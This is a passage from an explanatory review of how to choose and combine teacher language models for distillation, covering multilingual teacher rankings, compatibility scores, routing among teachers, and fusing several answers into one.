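| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 0.726 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 32 | 0.706 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
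| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 0.595 | 0.72 | 1.07 |
| Command A | 104 | 0.546 | 0.85 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 0.469 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | undisclosed | 0.461 | 0.84 | 1.43 |
| Granite 4.0 | 3 | 0.312 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Granite Micro | 0.4 | 0.304 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 0.140 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | −0.356 | 0.76 | 1.08 |

The ten PG-Scores average 0.39, so Llama 3.1 70B's score is well below average even though it is positive.

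The ranking of teachers depends heavily on which measures and languages are included. Granite 4.0 ranks first on student gains alone, but seventh by PG-Score. Its first place is due to Arabic, where it was the only teacher whose students improved on the base model. Without Arabic, the best teacher is Command A, the largest model of known size. In Czech, seven of the ten teachers have the same student result (E = 0.538), so differences in the Czech PG-Scores come almost entirely from the data measures.

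The teachers also ran at different sampling temperatures, because Miranda and colleagues followed each developer's recommendations. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random. The Gemma models ran at 1.0, Aya Expanse and Command A at 0.3, and the Granite models at 0, which means always choosing the most probable token. Two of the four data measures give higher scores to more diverse data, so some of Gemma's lead may come from its higher temperature. Xu and colleagues found that raising the temperature of a single teacher, Gemma 2 9B, improved its student.

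Scores differed more between languages than between most teachers. All ten teachers scored above zero in German and Spanish, and nine scored below zero in Arabic. Scores tended to be higher for languages that make up more of the text in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The rank correlation was 0.886 (1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated), but with only six languages, this is suggestive at best.

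### Whether size and test scores matter

Miranda and colleagues found no significant relationship between a teacher's size and its PG-Score. In their regression, the score rose by 0.053 for each unit of the logarithm of size, with a standard error of 0.080 and an approximate 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.21. If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in size could lower the score by up to 0.24 or raise it by up to 0.48. The upper figure exceeds the gap between first and seventh place in the table. The analysis had 27 data points, but these were three runs each of only nine models, so it could easily have missed a useful effect of size.

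The table contains some evidence that size helps. The PG-Score rises with size in all three families with more than one member (Gemma, Granite and Llama). Gemma 3, for example, scores 0.469 at 4 billion parameters, 0.595 at 12 billion and 0.726 at 27 billion. This is the reverse of Xu and colleagues' paradox. A regression across all the families could hide the pattern because they differ so much. On student gains alone, the pattern holds for Gemma and Granite but not for Llama, whose smaller model had the better students.

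The effect of a teacher's own test scores is just as uncertain. Its average on the three multilingual tests had an estimated effect of 1.387, with a standard error of 2.204. The study does show that choosing a teacher by size alone can lead to a very poor choice. Gemma 3 4B has about a seventeenth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 70B, but it had a much higher PG-Score and produced slightly better students.

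### What the data measures predict

Training a student for every candidate teacher takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict student performance from measurements of the data. Miranda and colleagues report that prompt diversity, length and fluent, varied answers "capture 93.3% of the variance in intrinsic data quality". The figure comes from principal component analysis, which replaces correlated measures with new combinations of them, ordered by how much of the variation each one covers. Four combinations covered 93.3% of the variation in six measures of the data, which shows that the measures overlap but not whether they predict student performance.

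A regression that used these combinations to predict student gains reached an R² of 0.664, where 1 would be perfect prediction. This figure may overstate how useful the regression is for choosing a teacher. Miranda and colleagues tested it on a fifth of the 180 results, and unless they kept repeated runs of the same teacher and language together, the test would have included near-copies of the training data. Language is also a strong predictor, since the average student gain was about 2.5 in German and −0.8 in Arabic. A regression could therefore do well by detecting the language from the data, without distinguishing good German teachers from bad ones. The direct rank correlation between the data measure I and the student measure E was only 0.41.

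Kim and colleagues write that five components explain 93.4% of the variance in student gains, but their regression on the same components has an R² of 0.325, which means the components explain only 32.5% of it. Miranda and colleagues' wording could lead readers to make the same mistake.

### Other students and family matching

A ranking of teachers is more useful if it also holds for other students. Miranda and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more base models as students in Arabic, German and Indonesian, and added two teachers. Rank correlations between the resulting lists ranged from 0.57 to 0.87, so the order changed noticeably between students. Gemma 3 27B was in the top three every time. Aya Expanse came fourth for the Qwen and Llama students, although Miranda and colleagues say it was also always in the top three. With a larger, 32-billion-parameter OLMo student, Gemma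 3 27B remained the best of three teachers at 0.805, while Aya Expanse fell to 0.227.

Miranda and colleagues also recommend choosing a teacher from the student's own family when nothing better is known. The table shows where one teacher from each family ranked among the twelve.

| Teacher | OLMo 3 7B student | Gemma 3 4B student | Qwen 3 8B student | Llama 3.1 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
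| Gemma 3 27B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

OLMo and Qwen teachers clearly did better with students from their own families. Gemma did well with every student, and the top three teachers for the Llama student were all Gemma models. Llama did poorly even with the Llama student. Miranda and colleagues infer that matching families helps only if the teacher is capable in the target languages. They suggest that related models share a tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens) and similar pretraining data. Part of the advantage may also come from the PG-Score, which rewards answers with low perplexity for the student's base model. A related teacher's answers are likely to have low perplexity whether or not the student learns more from them.

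Xu and colleagues found a similar advantage in English for Qwen and Gemma 2 students, measured by judges' preferences, which don't depend on perplexity. Their Gemma 2 2B student learned best from the instruction-tuned version of the same model. A possible drawback of sharing a base model is that the student may pick up traits of its teacher that are not visible in the text.

### The Tagalog test

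Miranda and colleagues tested their advice on Tagalog, a language they had not used to develop the score. They trained Gemma 3 4B on 10,000 examples from each source and evaluated the students on FilBench, a set of Filipino language tasks.

| Training data | FilBench score |
|---|---|
| Public Tagalog datasets | 47.24 |
| Written by GPT-4o mini | 47.67 |
| Written by Gemma 3 27B | 49.52 |
| Written by Gemma 3 27B, 25,000 examples | 49.73 |

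Switching the teacher from GPT-4o mini to Gemma 3 27B raised the score by 1.85 points, far more than adding 15,000 examples did. Data from GPT-4o mini was barely better than existing public data, some of which may be partly synthetic.

Miranda and colleagues also tried Aya Expanse, which did slightly better than GPT-4o mini, and they attribute the further gain from Gemma to the teacher and student being from the same family. But Gemma 3 27B was also their best teacher overall, and it may write better Tagalog. One author, a native speaker, rated 50 examples from each teacher without knowing which model had written them. Gemma averaged 4.10 out of 5 for fluency, GPT-4o mini 2.80 and Aya Expanse 2.48. Separating the two explanations would require training a student from another family on the same data.

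### Compatibility between teacher and student

Xu and colleagues explain their paradox by *compatibility*. A small model may learn little from answers that are too far from what it could write itself. They score a teacher by

CAR = r / (1 + βL)

where r is the average rating that a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) gives to the teacher's answers, L is the student's average loss on those answers before training, and β is a constant, set to 3. Averaged over five students, the rank correlation between this score and the student's results was 0.889. The reward model's rating alone reached 0.871, so accounting for compatibility added little.

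Compatibility seems to matter more for reasoning data, in which the teacher writes out long chains of steps. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teachers solve 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five base models on each set of solutions. Student results had an average rank correlation of 0.01 with teacher size and 0.23 with the teacher's own test score. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model scored 61.9% after learning from another Qwen of the same size, and 55.8% after learning from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Sharing a model family was not a reliable guide either, since a Llama student scored 28.2% with the small Qwen teacher and 23.7% with Nemotron-Super, which is derived from Llama.

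Yang and colleagues argue that a good solution should be new to the student but not alien to it. For each token, they take its *surprisal*, −log p, and its *rank* in the student's list of likely next tokens. They divide the sum of the ranks, each capped at 100, by the sum of the surprisals, and a lower ratio is better.

Three invented tokens illustrate the ratio. A token that the student ranks first with a probability of 0.9 has a ratio of 1/0.105, or about 9.5, because the student has little left to learn from it. A token ranked 60th with a probability of 0.001 does about as badly, at 60/6.9 ≈ 8.7. A token ranked second with a probability of 0.1 has a ratio of 2/2.3, or about 0.9, because it is unexpected but still within the student's reach.

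The ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with student results, but this fell to 0.70 with a cap of 50 instead of 100. The ratio could also pick teachers from a pool of six, using 200 solutions from each. Its top two choices gave an average accuracy of 48.3%, compared with 45.7% for the two largest teachers and 48.7% for the two best. These results come only from training on mathematical problems.

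Such measures often do best in the study that introduces them. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, score teachers by the student's gradients, the changes each example would make to its parameters. The score favours teachers whose examples produce small changes in directions that the rest of the data also covers. In their experiments, choosing a teacher by this score improved students by up to 7.4% over using the best-performing teacher, and the score reached correlations of up to 0.86. Its average correlation in Yang and colleagues' experiments was 0.59. A teacher's effectiveness also depends on the task as well as the student. Panigrahi and colleagues found that Gemma 2 models taught mathematics poorly despite solving it well, whereas Xu and colleagues found them among the best teachers for general requests.

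Researchers disagree about how familiar the data should be to the student. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, propose choosing the teacher whose opening tokens the student predicts best. Yang and colleagues found that choosing by how well the student predicts the whole solution worked no better than choosing the largest teacher. Results from Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, may reconcile these views. They trained students on either the most or the least probable available answer to each problem. After one pass through the data, the probable answers were better for students of every size. After five passes, they were still better for students of up to 4 billion parameters, but the 8-billion-parameter student did better with the improbable answers on nine of ten tests. Many of the margins were small, and Dang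 and colleagues report the best of 20 checkpoints on each test, which inflates the scores of both methods.

The teacher's own ability still matters. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) re-examined earlier experiments in which small models learned better from weaker teachers. In most of those settings, training on either teacher's solutions made the student worse than before, so the experiments compared only how much harm each teacher did. The earlier researchers had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which removed the stronger teacher's advantage on hard problems.

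Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers were far ahead of students, and kept every correct solution from each teacher. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, there were still signs that the smallest students learned better from the weaker teacher in eight of the eleven tasks where training helped. But where the teachers differed greatly in accuracy, students of the better teacher did at least as well as students of the weaker one. The benefit came mainly from having more correct solutions to train on. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets.

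Two smaller comparisons suggest looking at how well a teacher does the exact task that the student will learn. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), two teachers of the same size wrote summaries that scored 88.6 and 68.8 on a checklist. Their students, with under a billion parameters, scored 75.1 and 56.9, and the second student was no better than the untrained model. Teachers with similar accuracy can also differ in how well they teach. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) describes two teachers with accuracies of 58.98% and 58.92%, one of which had learned to reason more briefly. In a form of distillation that uses reinforcement learning, the briefer teacher's student reached 56.88% and the other teacher's student reached 58.96%, perhaps because the shorter reasoning left out steps that a small model needs.

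Benchmark scores can narrow the list of candidate teachers, but a trial with the intended student is a better basis for the final choice. For its family of small medical models, *MedPsy* (2026) picked the best of three candidate teachers on medical tests, then confirmed the choice by training students on the same prompts.

### Which teachers developers may use

Contract and licence terms, such as OpenAI's ban on training competing models, can rule out a teacher however effective it is. Downloadable models can also carry restrictions. In Miranda and colleagues' list of teachers, the two Cohere models, Aya Expanse and Command A, are licensed only for non-commercial use, so a company that plans to sell its student model would need a different licence from Cohere. Google and Meta release Gemma and Llama under their own licences, which developers need to check for conditions on training other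 models. Only the two Granite models on the list use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use.

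## Choosing among several teachers' answers

Because the best teacher depends on the language, the task and the student, some developers keep a pool of teachers and choose among them for each prompt. Researchers call this choice *routing*. Let q_k(x) be the quality of teacher k's answer to prompt x. Averaged over prompts,

E_x[max_k q_k(x)] ≥ max_k E_x[q_k(x)]

The left side is the average quality when the best teacher answers each prompt, and the right side is the average quality of the best single teacher. The two are equal if one teacher is at least as good as the others on every prompt. A pool therefore helps only if its teachers have different strengths and developers can tell which answer is best.

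Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, found large differences of this kind in mathematics. A strong teacher with shorter reasoning could solve only 7.4% of the problems that their system gave to teachers that reason at length. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, by contrast, three teachers answered the same 1.89 million queries, and students trained on the answers of one, AM-Thinking-v1, consistently did best, so routing is less useful in a case like that.

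### Four routing methods

*Multilingual Arbitration* (Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods. The paper is the conference version of the 2024 study that compared translated answers with direct ones.

*Random routing* assigns each prompt to a teacher by chance. It serves as a baseline because it uses several teachers without taking their strengths into account.

*Fixed routing* assigns prompts to teachers by a rule set in advance, such as one teacher per language, so developers must already know which teacher is good at what. It is still in use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing between two specialist teachers by type of task, with one for reasoning and agentic tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The student writes the answers and learns from the teacher's token probabilities, but the routing is still fixed. *Rethinking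 Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) also routes prompts by their known domain, and its training data include at most one verified answer per prompt. *MOPD-Router* (2026) calls routing by domain label "reliable but coarse" because one teacher then supervises the whole answer.

*Reward-based routing* has every teacher answer the prompt and keeps the answer that a reward model scores highest. If y_k is teacher k's answer, the rule is

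k* = argmax_k r_k, where r_k = RM(x, y_k)

Choosing among several teachers' answers is a form of best-of-N selection, in which developers collect N candidate answers and keep the one with the highest score. Here, the candidates come from different teachers instead of from repeated attempts by one teacher.

*Learned routing* trains a small model, the router, to predict the best teacher from the prompt alone. Developers first have all the teachers answer a set of training prompts and score the answers with the reward model. The router gives each teacher a probability, R(x), and training lowers

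L = KL(R(x), softmax(r)), where softmax(r)_k = exp(r_k) / Σ_j exp(r_j)

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the KL divergence measures how far the router's probabilities are from these target probabilities (zero means they are identical). If two answers score almost equally, the router learns to give their teachers similar probabilities. For a new prompt, only the teacher with the highest probability writes an answer.

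With nine teachers, reward-based routing requires nine answers and nine reward scores per prompt, while the other methods require one answer. Learned routing also requires training the router first. To train a router for a set of 50,000 prompts, Zhang and colleagues had 19 teachers answer 2,500 prompts, which produced 47,500 answers. Even if the chosen teachers then wrote new answers to all 50,000 prompts, the total would be 97,500 answers, compared with 950,000 for reward-based routing.

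### An example with three teachers

The reward scores in this example are invented.

| Prompt | Teacher A | Teacher B | Teacher C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish recipe | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Turkish maths problem | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| English letter | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| English maths problem | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The best single teacher is C, with an average of 1.625. Random routing would average 1.375. Fixed routing by language would choose C for Turkish and B for English, and average 1.75. Reward-based routing takes the highest score in each row and averages 2.25, but it needs twelve answers instead of four. A learned router that wrongly sent the English maths problem to B would average 2.125.

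For the Turkish recipe, the softmax of the three scores is (0.63, 0.23, 0.14). A router that predicted (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) would have a loss of 0.03, while one that predicted (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) would have a loss of 0.48.

The example treats the scores as true quality. In practice, a reward model makes mistakes, and choosing the highest-scoring answer favours answers whose scores are too high.

### The multilingual arbitration study

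Odumakinde and colleagues used the same 10,000 translated prompts and the same student, Aya 23 8B, as in their test of translated answers. With versions in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Turkish and Ukrainian, there were 70,000 prompts. The pool had nine teachers with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

- three general models, Aya 23 8B (the same model as the student), Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B
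- four regional models that the researchers trained themselves, for Germanic, Slavic, Romance and East Asian languages (they put Turkish in the East Asian group)
- one model specialised in Chinese and one in Turkish.

Fixed routing relied on the regional models. The single-teacher baselines used only the three general models. A reward model from Cohere chose the answers, and GPT-4 judged the students on 200 held-out prompts per language. The researchers used different models for these two jobs because a judge may favour answers it selected.

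Each cell in the table gives the routed student's win and loss percentages, averaged over the seven languages. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent's training data | Fixed routing | Reward-based routing | Learned routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random routing | 52.7 to 29.8 | 56.2 to 25.6 | 46.4 to 33.0 |
| Aya 23 alone | 53.6 to 35.0 | 57.9 to 31.6 | 50.9 to 35.0 |
| Llama 3 alone | 53.5 to 37.9 | 55.3 to 33.8 | 50.9 to 41.1 |
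| Gemma 2 alone | 47.9 to 42.2 | 49.3 to 38.5 | 45.0 to 43.6 |

The study's headline percentages are much larger than these margins because the study divides each margin by the loss rate. Reward-based routing won 56.2% of comparisons with random routing and lost 25.6%, a margin of 30.6 points, and 30.6/25.6 gives the reported gain of 119.5%.

Reward-based routing's gain over a single teacher was 56.5% (19.5 points) when averaged over the three teachers, and 28.1% (10.8 points) over Gemma 2, the best of them. The abstract of the 2024 preprint by Odumakinde and colleagues wrongly gives 56.5% as the gain over the best single teacher, but the preprint's list of findings correctly gives 28.1%. The gain over the best teacher matters more to developers who could find that teacher with a small trial. Learned routing beat Gemma 2 by only 1.4 points.

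### Which teachers the reward model chose

The next table gives the percentage of prompts for which reward-based routing chose each type of teacher. The last column is the relative gain in wins over losses against the single-teacher students.

| Language | Aya 23 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Regional | One-language | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 53.0 | 35.9 | 11.2 | none | none | 75.7 |
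| Chinese | 18.7 | 26.9 | 8.6 | 15.0 | 30.7 | 114.5 |
| English | 18.3 | 1.8 | 60.0 | 20.0 | none | 55.2 |
| French | 26.7 | 28.1 | 24.9 | 20.2 | none | 22.5 |
| German | 27.9 | 35.3 | 18.6 | 18.2 | none | 31.7 |
| Turkish | 36.9 | 33.6 | 8.9 | 20.0 | 0.6 | 52.2 |
| Ukrainian | 43.2 | 26.3 | 11.9 | 18.6 | none | 59.9 |

No teacher dominated in every language. Llama 3 wrote most of the English data but less than 12% of the data in four other languages. The Chinese specialist was chosen most often in Chinese, but the Turkish specialist was almost never chosen, even though it topped a public leaderboard for Turkish. Developers who picked a teacher for each language by reputation could therefore have chosen badly.

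The table also shows that each language had only three to five teachers. Odumakinde and colleagues write of nine answers per prompt, but these pools imply an average of about four. The smaller pools also reduce the advantage of the learned router, which was trained on 60,419 prompts and then routed only 70,000. If the training prompts were spread evenly over the languages, learned routing took about 320,000 answers in total, including those for training, and reward-based routing took about 290,000. Learned routing would need fewer answers only if the same router were used on much more data.

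The regional models never received more than an even share of the prompts. Yet fixed routing, which depended on them, was the second-best method against every opponent. This may be because the reward model and GPT-4 disagreed about the quality of these models' answers, or because students benefit from learning each language from a single, consistent teacher.

Odumakinde and colleagues report larger gains in languages with fewer resources. Reward-based routing beat the single teachers by 19.2 points in Turkish and Ukrainian, which they class as medium-resource, and by 13.2 points in the other five languages. The evidence for this pattern is weak. Across all seven languages, those leads average 14.9 points, which doesn't match the 19.5 in the main results, and the largest percentage gains were in Chinese and Arabic, both high-resource. Reward-based routing's lead over random routing was also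 almost the same in the two groups (32.6 and 32.3 points). The pattern is clearer for learned routing, which beat the single teachers by 18.1 points in the two medium-resource languages and 6.0 in the others.

### Other explanations for the gains

The routed students had access to teachers that the single-teacher students lacked. Odumakinde and colleagues trained the regional models partly on answers from Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters, so some of the benefit may have come indirectly from a much larger teacher. The regional models' training data also included prompts from Dolly, which also supplied the held-out test prompts. A fairer test would give every method the same pool of teachers and train a single-teacher student on each teacher in it.

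Longer answers may also have helped, because LLM judges and reward models often score them higher. The researchers measured the students' text in four languages, with answers limited to 600 tokens. Lexical diversity here means how long a stretch of text runs, on average, before its vocabulary becomes too repetitive.

| Student | Tokens per answer | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77 | 44.0 |
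| Aya 23 alone | 152 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3 alone | 142 | 49.5 |
| Gemma 2 alone | 141 | 52.5 |
| Random routing | 144 | 45.8 |
| Fixed routing | 161 | 50.8 |
| Reward-based routing | 164 | 52.0 |
| Learned routing | 243 | 51.1 |

Students trained with any of the three informed routing methods wrote longer answers than students trained on any single teacher. Length can't explain how the methods rank, because the student trained with learned routing wrote by far the longest answers but had the smallest margins. Length could still explain part of each margin, and the study has no comparison that controls for it.

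Gemma 2's student had the highest diversity score in the table, and random routing's student had the lowest of the trained students, so the scores don't support the idea that a mix of teachers makes each answer more varied. The learned router's student wrote the most difficult text, scoring 19.1 on the Gunning-Fog index, up from 15.8 before training. The index estimates the years of education a reader needs from sentence length and complex words, so it is a rough guide, especially outside English.

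Seven languages with 200 prompts each give 1,400 comparisons, so the 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way, or more if the translations of a prompt tended to have the same winner. Reward-based routing's lead of 10.8 points over Gemma 2 is outside this range, but learned routing's lead of 1.4 points could easily be noise. The choice of router also had a large effect. A smaller router, based on the 580-million-parameter mT5, gained 65.2% over random routing, compared with 40.6% for the Gemma 2 2B router in the main results. The researchers preferred the Gemma router because its student did better against Gemma 2 9B's student.

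Gains were much smaller on tests with fixed answers. On three tests of inference, common sense and story completion, the student averaged 58.41% before training. Fixed routing reached 59.87%, reward-based routing 59.53% and learned routing 59.25%, an average gain of 1.14 points, or about 2% in relative terms. Gemma 2 alone reached 59.30%, and even random routing reached 59.05%. Routing therefore mostly improved open-ended answers, as judged by GPT-4, and these multiple-choice tests may be poor measures of such writing.

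The study had no safety tests. The teacher that writes the most helpful answers in a language could also comply most often with harmful requests, and a reward model that scored only helpfulness would not filter out the harmful answers.

The controlled comparisons also don't show how routing works with much larger teachers. A bigger run covered 23 languages and about 1.36 million prompts, with teachers of up to 123 billion parameters. Its student beat Gemma 2 9B by 50.1% to 43.2% and Mistral 7B by 80.0% to 14.6%. It beat Gemma 2 in 19 languages but lost clearly to it in English, French and Spanish. Both opponents were released models, not students trained on the same prompts, so the results can't separate the effect of routing from that of the larger teachers and dataset.

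### Several teachers or several attempts

Reward-based routing chose among several answers to each prompt, while each single teacher gave only one. Some of its advantage could therefore come from selection alone. A better control is to sample several answers from one teacher and keep the best.

*COT-EVO* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) included this control in a study of biology and chemistry questions. The six sources of solutions were three reasoning models and a fourth model prompted in three different ways. One version of the data kept the best correct solution from all six sources. Another kept the best correct solution from 21 attempts by a single source, and the results reported are for whichever source worked best.

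Across three students and ten measures, selecting from several sources did better in 16 cases, worse in 12 and the same in two. It beat the best single source with one attempt in 19 of 30 cases. The advantages are modest, although the single-source results benefit from choosing the best source in hindsight.

The pool had a clearer advantage in the number of questions it could solve. Its six different attempts yielded usable solutions for 53.6% of the biology data and 52.4% of the chemistry data, compared with 49.8% and 38.9% for 21 similar attempts by one source. The larger training sets could also explain some of the students' gains.

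Zhang and colleagues compared one teacher with several on the same prompts. Their learned router also considered how well an answer suited the student. It learned from the combined score

r = 0.6 · r_quality + 0.4 · r_learnability

where learnability is the average log-probability that the student gives to the answer's tokens. For general requests, quality was a reward model's score, and for mathematics it was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the average over six tests of instruction following, truthfulness, general ability and mathematics. CAR is Xu and colleagues' score for choosing a single compatible teacher.

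| Student | Strongest teacher | Strong and weak teachers mixed | Single teacher chosen by CAR | Learned routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28.51 | 30.75 | 32.77 | 34.13 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.82 | 47.79 | 49.21 | 50.63 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.45 | 29.76 | 31.41 | 32.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.38 | 55.39 | 57.17 | 58.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.37 | 31.75 | 32.99 | 34.81 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing a suitable teacher, which added 1.6 to 4.3 points over using the strongest one. Routing each prompt added another 0.9 to 1.8 points. Mixing strong and weak teachers was never as good as using the single teacher chosen by CAR.

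In Zhang and colleagues' study, the learned router did about as well as scoring every teacher's answer. On general requests, students trained with the two methods scored within 0.7 points of each other, and the router was slightly better for two of the five students. The teachers ranged from small models to one with 405 billion parameters, so the best teacher may have been easier to predict than in Odumakinde and colleagues' study, where the teachers were similar in size.

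### When mixing teachers does harm

If developers assign prompts at random, with probability w_k for teacher k, SFT trains the student towards the mixture

P_mix(y | x) = Σ_k w_k P_k(y | x)

A student that matched this mixture perfectly would write answers of the pool's average quality, so it could not beat a student that perfectly matched the best teacher. A real student may do worse than the average if it can't reproduce several styles at once. In Odumakinde and colleagues' study, random routing lost to Llama 3 alone, 42.8% to 47.2%, with the same number of examples, and Llama 3 was not the best single teacher.

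Odumakinde and colleagues also trained a student on all the teachers' answers, which gave it several times as much data. The student trained with reward-based routing still beat it in all seven languages, by an average of 49.8% to 33.4%. The extra answers were the ones the reward model had ranked lower, so their quality may explain the result as much as any conflict between teachers.

Conflict seems more likely in reasoning data, where two correct solutions may take different paths from the first line. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Merge-of-Thought Distillation*, had four teachers solve the same 200 mathematics problems and kept one correct solution per teacher for each problem. They then trained some students on one teacher's solutions and others on all four teachers' solutions, for the same number of steps. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics competitions.

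| Student | Before training | Best single teacher | All four teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 71.46 | 71.88 | 72.50 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.59 | 76.98 | 75.94 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 75.77 | 78.65 | 76.67 |

The combined data was slightly better for the smallest student and worse for the two larger ones. A second set of 200 problems gave the same pattern. The combined data was about four times larger, so each solution appeared about a quarter as often during training. It also included solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and training on those alone left all three students worse than before. This one unsuitable teacher could account for much of the harm.

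Shen and colleagues addressed this by training a separate copy of the student on each teacher's solutions for 50 steps, averaging the copies' parameters, and repeating. This raised the three students' scores to 74.48, 78.13 and 80.63, and removing DeepSeek-R1 lowered them slightly. The procedure used up to 1,000 training steps in total, compared with 250 for the other methods, so the extra training may explain part of the gain.

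*Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem in very small students, which learned to answer multiple-choice questions from the teachers' explanations. Accuracy fell as the number of teachers grew. With four teachers, a student of 783 million parameters scored 62.5% when trained on all the explanations, 62.8% with a standard method that uses one teacher's explanations, and 63.2% when trained on only the correct answers. When a router chose one explanation per question, the score rose to 67.2%. Routing also performed well on datasets outside the training domains.

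Instead of choosing one teacher, Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, give each teacher's solution a weight that changes during training. A solution receives more weight if it makes the student more confident of the correct final answer, especially at words such as "therefore", and if it resembles the other teachers' solutions. It receives less weight if the student finds its text improbable. With s_k for the combined score, L_k for the loss on teacher k's solution and τ for a constant that controls how strongly the best scores dominate, training lowers

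L = Σ_k w_k L_k, where w_k = exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

For a 1.5-billion-parameter student, plainly averaging the four teachers improved on the untrained model but did worse than the weighted version, and its results varied more. Removing the comparison with other teachers lowered scores by 4.6% on mathematics and 5.5% on other reasoning tests. Removing the measure of confidence in the correct answer lowered scores on the other reasoning tests by 9.7%.

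These results suggest that developers should weight or filter the teachers' solutions before mixing them, but they don't establish that this method is best. Cui and colleagues write that it beat every baseline on the mathematics tests, but on one test the small student scored 56.2% with it and 58.1% with an earlier multi-teacher method. They also ran each baseline in its original settings, so the methods they compared may differ in more than how they combine teachers. Rewarding agreement is also risky, because a correct solution that only one teacher finds would lose weight to a mistake that the others share.

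## Merging several teachers' answers into one

Routing and weighting leave each answer as its teacher wrote it. In *fusion*, another model, the merging model, reads the prompt and all the candidate answers, then writes a new answer for the student to learn from.

### How fusion differs from selection

Let C = {y₁, …, y_N} be the candidate answers to prompt x, and let y* be the final answer. Best-of-N always returns a member of C. Fusion uses a merging model F instead:

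y* is drawn from F(· | x, y₁, …, y_N)

The result can be any text, including a copy of one candidate. If q is an answer's true quality, then selection satisfies

minᵢ q(yᵢ) ≤ q(y*) ≤ maxᵢ q(yᵢ)

so even a perfect scoring function can't do better than the best candidate. Fusion has neither limit. A fused answer can be better than every candidate, or worse than every candidate.

Suppose three teachers answer the earlier German request for a shopping list for an Erntedankfest meal for six (answers translated here into English).

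| Teacher | Answer |
|---|---|
| A | Bread, pumpkin, potatoes, apples. |
| B | 2 loaves of bread, 1 pumpkin, 1.5 kg of potatoes. |
| C | Bakery: bread. Market: pumpkin, potatoes, grapes. Shop just before the festival on the fourth Thursday of November. |

Teacher C gives the date of American Thanksgiving, but Germans usually celebrate Erntedankfest on the first Sunday in October. Best-of-N can only return a list without quantities (A), without fruit (B) or with the wrong date (C). A good fused answer would be "Bakery: 2 loaves of bread. Market: 1 pumpkin, 1.5 kg of potatoes, 6 apples, grapes." It combines B's quantities with C's layout and the fruit from A and C, and omits the date.

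The merging model supplied the number of apples itself, so fusion can also add mistakes that no teacher made. Comparing the candidates would not expose the wrong date, because only C mentions one. The merging model has to correct the date without help from the other candidates or leave it out.

*LLM-Blender* (2023) argued for merging answers because selection can't produce anything better than the best candidate. It ranked the candidates by comparing them in pairs, then merged the top few with a 3-billion-parameter model trained for that task. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) instead prompted a general-purpose model to merge the answers, and arranged the models in layers so that later ones could build on earlier answers.

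### The Fusion-of-N experiment

Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025), in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, reduced the procedure to one merging step and compared it with best-of-N in many languages. They took 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public English collection, and machine-translated them into nine languages. Five teachers (Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Command A) each wrote one answer per prompt.

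For one dataset, a reward model from Cohere chose the best of the five answers. For the other, Cohere's 111-billion-parameter Command A merged them. Its instructions, in English for every language, were to compare the candidates' strengths and weaknesses, then write an answer that combined the best parts. In early trials, telling the model to discard the worst parts as well proved important.

The student was an instruction-tuned model with 111 billion parameters. Both versions learned from the same prompts with the same training settings, so any difference between them should come from how the candidates became one answer. Fusion used more computation because a large model had to read five answers and write a sixth.

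The table gives the average results. The win rate is against Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult prompts in 11 languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. GeoFactX tests reasoning about geographical facts in five languages, and MGSM tests school mathematics in 11. For these two tests, the training data also included geography and mathematics prompts.

| Measure | Before training | Best-of-N | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
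| Win rate on open-ended prompts (%) | 22.8 | 43.8 | 46.3 |
| Translation from English (xCOMET) | 82.0 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| GeoFactX, correct answers (%) | 47.2 | 52.4 | 54.2 |
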